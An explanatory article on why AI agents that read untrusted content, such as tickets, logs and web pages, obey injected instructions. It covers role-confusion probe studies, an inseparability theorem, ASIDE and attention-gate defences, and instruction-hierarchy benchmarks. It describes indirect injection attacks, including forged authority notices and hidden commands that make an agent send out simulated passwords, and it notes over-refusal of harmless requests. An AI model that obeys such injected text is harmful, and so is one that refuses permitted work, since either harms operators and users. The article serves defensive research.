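# Why AI agents that read untrusted content are hard to keep within instructed limits

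## What an agent reads and what limits it is given

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads some text, outputs a request for an action such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result, and selects the next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and look after computer systems. The company or person that deploys an agent, its operator, usually tells it in ordinary prose what it may and may not do. These instructions go into the same stream of text as the emails, support tickets, log files and web pages that the agent later reads, many of them written by strangers. This arrangement is inexpensive and flexible, but the limits work only as long as the model keeps identifying which instructions to follow.

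A hypothetical online shop has a support agent. The agent's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of everything the model reads, sets three limits. The agent may refund at most $100 per customer per day. It must never reveal another customer's records. It may read the production logs, which record the activity of the shop's live software, but it may not change any settings. Support staff ask the agent to clear the ticket queue, and customers can chat with it on the shop's website. It can call programs, known as tools, to fetch tickets, look up customers, issue refunds, send replies and run commands on the shop's servers.

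### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, often called the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.
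2. The model generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as "look up customer 5512".
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the context and sends the whole text back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of asking for another tool. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, a paper on a security layer for agents, treat other popular agents as variants of essentially the same workflow and put its central step in a formula. If H(t) is the history at step t, a list of messages that each have a role and some content, then

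H(t+1) = H(t) followed by (tool, result)

In the shop, H(0) holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and a staff member's request to clear the queue. The model requests the first ticket, and H(1) is H(0) followed by that ticket, a customer's complaint about a cracked $60 kettle. The model then requests the order, and H(2) is H(1) followed by the order record. H(3) adds the confirmation of a $60 refund. The formula is slightly simplified because Codex also appends the model's own request and a record of its reasoning.

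Text that enters the history stays there. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the kettle complaint is part of the model's input at every later step, even when the agent has moved on to other tickets. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. The main exception is compaction, in which Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when a session passes a set threshold, because every model has a maximum input length.

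The formula also has no term for who wrote the tool's result. It includes whatever the tool returns, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the basic loop has no safety check at that point.

### Tokens and role tags

Before the model processes the context, software converts it into tokens. Each token is an integer that stands for a word, a piece of a word or some other small unit. The $100 rule, the kettle complaint and the order record all become parts of one long sequence of integers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as the model's "entire universe".

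Role tags in the text an agent reads mark whether the next stretch comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and each tag implies a degree of trust. According to Ye and colleagues, a user tag is meant to mark outside text that needs a response, and a tag for the model's own reasoning is meant to mark text to trust and act on. Tool tags are meant to mark outside text that the model should use but never obey.

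The model does not choose these tags. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, specifies that the application always sets a message's role. In a properly built harness, then, the customer who wrote the kettle ticket cannot remove the tool tag around it. But the customer can still write in the style of someone with more authority, and Ye and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking often follows the style rather than the tag.

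Role names vary between companies. OpenAI keeps the "system" role for its own messages and gives businesses that build on its models a "developer" role one rank below. Most people call the operator's instructions the system prompt, whatever the role is called.

### Who can write to each source

A role tag records how text reached the model, not who wrote it. The shop's own price list and a stranger's blog post both arrive as tool results.

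OpenAI and Anthropic take similar positions on whose instructions an agent should follow, but they set them out differently. OpenAI ranks messages by role, in what it calls the instruction hierarchy. Tool messages are at the bottom with "No Authority", as are quoted text and attachments inside anyone else's message. A user can still ask the agent to follow the steps in a particular document, in which case the authority comes from the user. OpenAI revised the document that sets out this ranking in August 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* concerns the ranking. Anthropic classifies people instead of messages. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to, such as operators and users. The model should also consider the interests of third parties, but they are not principals.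 In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a study of sellers who try to steer other people's shopping assistants, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to published content, arguing that being allowed to publish something an agent will read gives the publisher no right to direct the agent.

| Source | Who can write to it | Authority over the agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | Sets the standing rules |
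| User message | The user, plus the author of anything the user pastes in | The user may direct the agent within the operator's rules; the author of pasted text may not |
| Ticket | Any customer, and often anyone who can email the support address | None; the ticket is a request for the shop to judge |
| Application log | The shop's software, which copies in text from visitors | None |
| Code repository | The shop's developers, outside contributors, authors of imported code | None, unless the operator or user tells the agent to follow a particular file |
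| Web page | The site's owner, and often commenters and advertisers | None |
| Saved memory | The agent, using material from earlier sessions | No more than the original author had |

The log is easy to misjudge because the shop's own software writes every line, yet many lines contain text supplied by visitors. When a login fails, the software may record whatever the visitor typed into the username box. When an address form rejects a postcode, the error message may include the rejected text. Web servers also commonly record a request header that gives the browser's name and version. The visitor's computer supplies that header, so the visitor can put any text in it. An agent that reads production logs is therefore reading text from strangers, delivered by a system that the shop owns and trusts. The shop's third limit permits this exposure, although it looks like the most cautious one because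 it allows only reading.

Saved memory causes a similar problem after a delay. An agent that keeps notes on returning customers might copy a line from a ticket into one of them. When the agent reads the note weeks later, the line looks like its own, with no sign that a customer wrote it.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The resulting attack is called "prompt injection", a name that predates most agents. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted some examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage that contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of translating it. Willison, a software developer, compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the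 database executes part of the text.

In those first examples, the attacker's text came in as the user's own input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could stay out of the conversation by leaving instructions where a model would later fetch them. They named this indirect prompt injection, and listed web pages, social media posts, shared code, emails and personal documents as possible carriers. In one test, web page text hidden from human visitors influenced the Bing chatbot when it read the page. They also described how an attacker could get an injection copied into a model's memory, so that it would remain after the session ended.

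*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user is the adversary and adds a hostile instruction to the query. In indirect injection, the user's query is harmless, but the agent retrieves content that contains a hostile instruction. In the shop, a customer who poses as a manager in the chat window to get a $500 refund is attempting direct injection. If the same customer puts the same words in a ticket, and a staff member innocently asks the agent to clear the queue, the injection is indirect, and the staff member may never see the ticket.

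### Instructed and enforced limits

All three of the shop's limits are instructed limits, meaning they exist only as text in the context. The refund tool will pay out any amount, so if the model calls it for $500, the harness will issue the refund. The lookup tool will open any customer's record. The agent reads the logs through the same login that the operations staff use to change settings.

An enforced limit is a rule that software or permissions outside the model apply, whatever the model outputs. It naturally belongs between steps 2 and 3 of the loop, after the model has proposed a call and before the call takes effect. The refund service could reject any payment that would take a customer's total past $100 in a day. The lookup tool could open only the record of the customer who filed the ticket. The shop could give the agent a login that can only read logs. Teaching slides from UT Austin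 describe such a boundary as one that holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

Real products mix limits that software enforces with limits that are only written down, and the two can be hard to tell apart from inside the context. At the start of a session, Codex gives the model a written description of its sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files its commands can change and whether they can reach the network. The sandbox does exist, but Bolin notes that it covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions. A sentence about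 what the agent may do with one of those tools would read the same whether or not any software enforced it.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much stricter wording of an instructed limit helps, using a rule close to the shop's rule on customer records. It started from the premise that an agent may have good reason to see information but no permission to pass it on. The researchers asked five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. The context included the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, a privacy policy, and a memo from a source with no authority that presented those details as required. The models put protected details into the tool call in 66.7% of sessions under the weakest of four policies and in 26.7% under the strictest.

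That is a large improvement from wording alone, but it varied widely between models. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. The experiment was small, with 30 sessions at each policy level, and the researchers recorded the proposed calls without sending anything, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often deployed agents leak. The variation between models is more useful, because it shows that an operator cannot tell from the text of a rule whether a given model will follow it.

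### Three ways an instructed limit fails

An agent can stop following an instructed limit even when nobody attacks it. After the shop's agent has worked through two hundred tickets in a day, the $100 rule may still be at the top of the context, but far from the text the model is working on. Or compaction may have produced a summary that mentions a $100 maximum but leaves out "per day". In either case, the agent might refund $80 to a customer who already received $80 earlier that day.

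A limit can also be unclear about a particular case. Suppose the shop has charged a customer twice for a $160 order. Returning the second payment might count as a refund, which the rule forbids at that size, or as correcting a billing error, which the rule does not mention. The limit on settings has similar gaps, since whoever wrote it may never have considered whether restarting a frozen program changes a setting. In such cases, the agent may remember the rule perfectly and still have to guess what the operator would want.

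Finally, content can override a limit. For example, a ticket includes a paragraph written like a notice from the shop's finance department, saying the cap does not apply this week, and the agent pays out $160.

In all three cases, the shop's accounts would show $160 refunded to one customer in one day, but the fixes differ. A refund service that enforces the cap would have blocked the excess refunds caused by both the forgotten rule and the forged notice, because it keeps its own total and doesn't read the ticket. It would also have blocked the refund of the duplicate charge, which the shop owes, and someone would still have to decide what the rule should have been.

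## Why a model can mistake data for instructions

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that is now rare on websites because programmers changed how they send commands to databases. Suppose a page on the shop's website looks up orders by surname. A vulnerable program sends its own command and the visitor's text to the database as one string.

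A parameterised query sends the command and the surname separately. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure from that. The program then supplies the surname, which can fill the slot but can't alter the structure. If a visitor types a database command into the box, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname.

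*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection and SQL injection in the same family as buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program. Engineers contained the older attacks mainly by separating code from data, after attempts to recognise hostile input had failed. SQL's grammar lets a database tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

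The shop's agent reads a ticket to decide whether the customer should get a refund, so the ticket has to affect what the agent does. The shop therefore can't confine the ticket to a slot that holds only data, as it can with a surname, which never needs to affect which command the database runs.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against relying on the comparison with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the centre in December 2025, David C argued that engineers who know SQL injection well tend to assume that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. In his account, a model only ever predicts the next token and does not treat data and instructions separately, so training it to favour instructions over data, or marking the data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

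David C suggested a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges tricks into misusing its greater privileges. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he called language models "inherently confusable". He advised organisations to limit the damage a confused model can do, or not to use one where they can't accept the remaining risk. As a warning, he noted that attackers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

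His description is accurate about the input, which is a single sequence of tokens, but it leaves open what happens inside the model. Predicting the next token well often requires some record of who is speaking, because a user's question and a line from a log are likely to be followed by different text. Models form such a record, and researchers can measure how closely it follows the role tags.

### Role probes and role confusion

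A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer of the model revises that list using the surrounding text. Ye and colleagues trained "role probes" to read the speaker's role from these numbers. A role probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers for one token and estimates the probability of each role: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply, or tool. The probability of the user role is the token's "Userness":

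Userness(t) = P(user | h(t))

Here h(t) is the list of numbers for token t at a given layer.

Real conversations make poor training material for such a probe because the text inside user tags nearly always sounds like a user. The researchers instead made five copies of each passage of ordinary web text and wrapped each copy in the tags for a different role. For each model, 250 passages of 1,024 tokens gave 1,250 training sequences. Since the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only how the tag changed the model's numbers.

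The researchers then applied the probes to text whose style did not match its tag. In a short conversation about growing tomatoes, the model's replies scored 96% on average as assistant text with the correct tags and 92% with all tags removed. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the replies still scored 92% as assistant text and only 1% as user text. Since the probes had learned only to detect tags, this suggests that the model uses much the same internal signal for text that has a role's tag and text that sounds like that role.

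For an agent, the important case is a tool result that contains text written like a user's request. Ye and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, using user messages from 200 real conversations. "Toolness" is the probability of the tool role.

| Model | Userness under a user tag | Userness under a tool tag | Toolness under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
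| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tag determined which role the model perceived, Userness in the third column would be close to zero. Ye and colleagues call this effect "role confusion", in which text that imitates a role acquires the authority of that role.

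They also tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks. An agent had to summarise web pages in which the researchers had hidden a command to send a file of simulated passwords to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it using 212 templates, some of which stated that the user had written the command. They made 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the Userness of the command itself. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. The paper also describes an attack that uses forged reasoning, and its success rose with role confusion in a similar way.

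These results help explain why an agent can pass one test and fail a slightly different one. According to Ye and colleagues, an agent can resist a hidden command by registering that the command came from a tool and so has no authority, which would work for any wording, or by recognising a type of attack from its training. They conclude that current models rely on recognising attacks. The shop's agent might therefore refuse a ticket that resembles known attacks but still obey the forged notice from the finance department, because that notice reads like ordinary office correspondence.

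The probe results may also explain why long system prompts become less effective. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less it registered as system text, and adding more system tags did not change this.

The evidence that role confusion causes successful attacks is good but incomplete. Keeping the command fixed rules out differences between commands as an explanation. But a sentence that attributes the command to the user may make it more plausible, apart from any effect on Userness. The four probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and larger models may behave differently.

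A later test on two newer models supports part of the account. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to measure how far untrusted text registered as system text. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen harmless input (0.5 is chance). The probes scored 0.82 on a Qwen model and 0.80 on a Gemma model for successful attacks, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. Role confusion was therefore more closely associated with successful attacks, although the difference on Gemma was small.

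A different signal, which measured how far the model's attention had moved away from the trusted task, did better, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 on the successful attacks. Attention is the step in which a model, while processing one token, weights other tokens and draws information from them. To carry out an injected instruction, the model has to draw on the text that contains it, so this signal is more directly related to that behaviour.

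A model can also recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and others on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 steps where the agent had just read an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. This weakens the claim that prompt injection is purely a failure of perception. It doesn't refute role confusion, since a model could write that a passage looks risky while its internal numbers still mark the passage as a user's request. But it means that a model with an accurate record of who wrote what might still do the wrong thing.

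### The inseparability theorem

Role probes measure particular models, and better training might improve later ones. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that training alone can never guarantee that the usual kind of model will keep instructions separate from data.

A model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token before any other processing. A standard model has one embedding per token, so "refund" starts out as the same numbers whether it comes from the system prompt or from a support ticket. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

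Now imagine a detector that receives one internal representation and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector could achieve is

error = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. If P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities that trusted and untrusted text produce the representation z, then

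TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

with the sum taken over all possible representations. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical, which leaves the detector guessing with a 50% error rate. It is 1 when they don't overlap at all, which allows perfect detection. In between, the best strategy is to name whichever source produces that representation more often, and this goes wrong only where the two overlap.

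If TV is 0.98, the formula gives an error rate of ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%. For example, suppose the detector classifies 500 trusted and 500 untrusted passages. In each group, 490 passages have representations that the other source never produces, so the detector gets them all right. The remaining 10 trusted and 10 untrusted passages share the same representations. However the detector classifies those 20, it will get 10 wrong on average, which is 1% of the 1,000 passages.

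The proof adds two further steps. One concerns attention. The internal state from which the model produces a tool call is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens:

state = Σ (weight × value) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted tokens

Setting every untrusted weight to zero would keep a ticket from influencing the refund, but the agent then couldn't read the ticket. Training can cover only some of the unlimited ways to express the same content, which include paraphrase, translation, unusual characters and meaningless additions. Correct behaviour on the examples it covers doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

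Pant and colleagues conclude from these steps that no method working entirely inside such a model can guarantee what they call Semantic-Faithful Control. This property requires that if two untrusted texts mean the same thing, the model makes the same decisions after reading either, including whether to refuse and which tools to call.

The argument is weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. Its formula applies the standard result for telling two distributions apart, so its conclusion depends on how much the distributions for instructions and data overlap. They clearly overlap for raw embeddings, because the same words appear in both kinds of text. But a model computes its actions from later layers, where each token's numbers also reflect the tags and text around it. The paper only assumes that the distributions overlap in those layers.

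Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They compared 300 instruction sequences with 300 user sequences, using a measure of distance between distributions other than TV. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer they measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 near the output. This shows that the model partly separates the two kinds of text and then loses some of that separation. The measurements don't prove that the distributions overlap, since two distributions can be fairly close by this measure without overlapping at all.

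Even if the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that the error rate is above zero, so it could be as low as one in a billion. But an average can be misleading when an attacker chooses the input. In the example with 1,000 passages, an attacker who could find the 10 confusing passages would use only those. The paper's version of the bound for this case lets the attacker choose text that brings the distributions as close together as possible, but the paper gives no figure for how close that is.

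The property in the theorem, Semantic-Faithful Control, is also an imperfect stand-in for resistance to prompt injection. It requires an agent to behave consistently across texts with the same meaning, so an agent that obeyed every forged finance notice, however it was phrased, would have the property. An agent could also refuse every notice and still lack the property, if it was slightly more likely to look up an order after one phrasing than another. The proof is best read as a reason not to treat success on a finite set of attacks as a guarantee. In the paper's behavioural test, Llama 3.1 8B and another small model, Mistral 7B, refused all five attacks, though the injected text changed the length and wording of some answers.

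The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce separation, such as models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, models that block attention from certain untrusted tokens, and systems in which outside software authorises each action. Pant and colleagues also name ASIDE, which changes the embedding step, as an early example of the separation they recommend.

### The separation score and ASIDE

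To tell whether a new design helps, researchers need to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. Zverev and others introduced such a measure in an earlier paper, along with a dataset of 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and some data to apply it to. The test adds a short, unrelated instruction to each pair, once in the instruction part and once in the data part, and compares the model's outputs. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

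For example, the instruction might be to summarise a customer's complaint, and the extra instruction might ask for the capital of France. If the question is part of the instruction, the reply should include "Paris". If the question is inside the complaint, the summary can mention that the customer asked it but shouldn't answer it. Testing both positions matters because a model that ignored every extra instruction would otherwise look safe. The score measures average behaviour on harmless additions, not what a determined attacker could achieve. None of the models in the earlier paper reliably separated instructions from data, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) solved the problem.

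Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model's first step instead. The surrounding software tells the model which tokens are instructions and which are data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation turns a pair such as (0.3, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.3), so the word "refund" has one set of numbers in the system prompt and a different set in a ticket. It adds no parameters, and it keeps the length of the embedding and the relationships between data words, so the model can reuse most of what it has already learned. An attacker can write a fake tag in a ticket but can't undo the rotation, because the software assigns the role by where the text came from.

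The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 examples of instructions and data, none of them attacks. For comparison, they gave standard versions of the models the same training, plus special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. ASIDE raised separation scores over these versions by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The ASIDE versions were about as useful on most measures, although Mistral carried out fewer of the instructions it should have followed.

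ASIDE also reduced the average success of indirect attacks across the six models. The benchmarks in the table place hostile or unrelated instructions in the data.

| Benchmark | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. On the last benchmark, attack success fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B. Against direct attacks, ASIDE lowered average attack success by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and by 2.7 on a third, and made no difference on a fourth.

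Several experiments suggest that the rotation itself produced the gains. The researchers trained a classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, it was 100% accurate from the start. In the standard model, an internal signal that normally marks text as an instruction was active on 39% of the tokens in instructions hidden inside data, compared with 15% under ASIDE. When the researchers gave the hidden instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, the ASIDE model carried them out almost twice as often.

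In the standard model, the classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens fairly reliably after several layers. Some information about the source was therefore present, even though role probes on other models detected mostly style. ASIDE makes that information available earlier and more clearly, but attacks still succeed against it. Even perfect information about where text came from, which, by the inseparability theorem, a standard model can't guarantee, is evidently not enough to keep a model from following instructions in that text.

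Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single exchanges in which every token's role was known in advance, not on agents that call tools over many steps. They used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to ASIDE.

### Attention gates and the limits of separation

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested ASIDE in that harder setting, on gpt-oss-20b. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE. The converted model largely lost the ability to make usable tool calls. It completed 10% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work for agents, and almost none on three similar benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it did as well as the original model when the prompt had no worked examples, but with five examples it scored 52.1% to the original's 68.3%. Shilov and colleagues suspect that retraining the whole model on a narrow set of single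 exchanges caused the damage. If so, better training data might repair it.

Shilov and colleagues' own design changes only attention, not the embeddings. In each layer, many "heads" perform attention in parallel, each with its own weights. The design gives every head a small set of adjustable gates, which multiply its weights according to whether a token is trusted. The head then rescales its weights to add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a staff member's request and an instruction in a ticket. If the gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.05. After rescaling, the request gets 91% of the attention and the ticket's instruction gets 9%.

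The gates differ between heads, so some heads can largely ignore the ticket while others continue to read it. The design trains 18,432 parameters in gpt-oss-20b, which has about 21 billion. Unlike ASIDE, it learns from examples of injected instructions, paired with answers that follow or ignore them.

The researchers also trained other models to write attacks, rewarding them for success against a particular target. The best attacker succeeded in 97% of attempts against the original gpt-oss-20b and 10% against the gated version. On Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, the figures were 99% and 1%. When the researchers repeated the role-probe test on gpt-oss-20b, the gated model recognised tool results much more accurately and represented injected text less strongly as coming from the user. This fits the role confusion account and shows that changing a model can alter how it represents roles.

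An attacker with full access to the gated model's internal numbers could still reach a 50% success rate, although this took about three times as much computation. The gated Llama model also completed only 18.3% of tasks on one agent benchmark, down from 33.7% without the gates, though it performed about as well as the original on the others. When gpt-oss-20b had to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, the gates reduced the share it flagged from 11% to 3%. An operator might therefore see fewer successful attacks but also get fewer warnings of attempted ones.

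Both designs rely on other software to identify untrusted text. Strict separation of instructions from data also doesn't suit every task. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, where the agent may need to follow instructions that come with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google, adds the example of learning to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation. An agent that treated all outside text as data would fail at these tasks, so someone has to decide when it may follow what it reads.

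Separating instructions from data also does not protect an agent against false information. The same position paper notes that hostile data can corrupt the details of an agent's tool calls even if the agent follows no outside instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports attacks on web and coding agents that exploit the lack of isolation between trusted and untrusted data. In the shop, a customer's false report of a cracked kettle contains no instruction, so an agent that separated instructions from data perfectly might still refund the $60.

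## Ranking instructions by source, and where the ranking fails

The instruction hierarchy is a compromise between treating all outside text as data and obeying all of it. A model ranks instructions by source and follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. Models learn this ranking in training and no software enforces it, so its value depends on how reliably a model applies it.

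### The original proposal

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of access. The paper proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, which should outrank search results and other text from tools.

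Many lower-ranked instructions are harmless. A car dealer's chatbot should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish, because that fits the dealer's purpose, but not if the user tells it to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues called the first kind of instruction "aligned" and the second "misaligned". They wanted a model to ignore misaligned instructions if it could still carry on with its task, and otherwise to refuse.

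"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training examples for lower-ranked instructions that are aligned or misaligned with higher-ranked ones. For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. To cover indirect injection, a second model inserted instructions into search results and was rewarded when they confused the first model. The correct answer was still the one that fitted the original results.

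This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against system prompt extraction by 63%. It also raised the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety training, by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests. This problem, known as over-refusal, recurs in later work because a model can resist every attack by never following lower-ranked instructions.

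### Early tests

Two benchmarks from February 2025 found that most models did not follow the ranking reliably. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on conflicts simple enough for a program to check the outcome. For example, the system message required at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. When given only one such constraint, the models obeyed it in 75% to 91% of cases. When two constraints conflicted, the average share of responses that satisfied only the higher-ranked one ranged from 9.6% for a small Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Some of the other responses satisfied neither constraint, so the models did not always obey the user when they failed.

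The models also had biases that overrode the ranking. For instance, all six tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, whichever the system message required. Increasing model size helped little, as Llama 3.1 averaged 10.1% with 8 billion parameters and 16.4% with 70 billion.

Stating the ranking in the prompt had mixed results. When the system message specified which constraint should take priority, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 20.3% to 44.3%, but GPT-4o's fell from 47.0% to 36.6%. Both scored over 70% when the prompt also labelled the two constraints by number. Operators can rarely do this, because they can't label an instruction that a customer hasn't written yet.

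*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks and included conflicts with earlier conversation and tool results. It compared each model's score on the plain task with its score when a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with the task.

| Model | Plain task | With a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 44.3 |
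| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 14.0 |

When the conflicting instruction was an injection in a tool result, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 79 to zero. The scoring is a little harsh, because a model loses marks for asking which instruction to follow, and the shop's agent would sometimes be right to ask. But that doesn't explain drops this large. Zhang and colleagues thought GPT-4o's lead probably reflected OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. *Control Illusion* offers some support for this, since it found that GPT-4o almost never followed the lower-ranked constraint in responses that mentioned the conflict.

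### The ranking as a formula

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with a new set of training tasks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, ranked four roles, with the developer between the system and the user, and defined the hierarchy with sets. B(0) is the set of all possible responses. C(i) is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, counting down from the highest role. At each step,

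B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i), if any response is in both sets

B(i) = B(i−1), otherwise

In the shop, the operator's $100 cap first rules out every response that refunds more. A staff member then asks for replies in French. The agent can do this within the cap, so both instructions apply. The agent then reads a ticket containing a demand for a $160 refund. The cap has already ruled out refunds that large, so the agent should ignore the demand.

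Read literally, the formula gives tool results too much authority. Suppose the ticket contained an instruction to sign the shop up for a newsletter. No rule forbids this, so the instruction wouldn't conflict with any higher-ranked one, and the agent would have to obey it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids the problem by giving tool messages no authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) instead defines conflict more broadly, so that an action outside what the operator and user have authorised counts as a conflict even if no rule mentions it. Under either approach, the model has to judge what its task covers as well as where each message came from.

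### Training on IH-Challenge

The new tasks use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong. A model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated, even though it understands the ranking. A grader that is itself a model may make mistakes. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

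Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks simple. Each one has a high-ranked instruction, a blank space for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", to produce valid JSON (a standard data format), or never to reveal a certain PIN. The correct outcome depends only on the high-ranked instruction, so the program doesn't have to analyze the attack. For the PIN task, it just searches the response for the PIN. The researchers left out tasks such as jailbreaks, where success is a matter of opinion.

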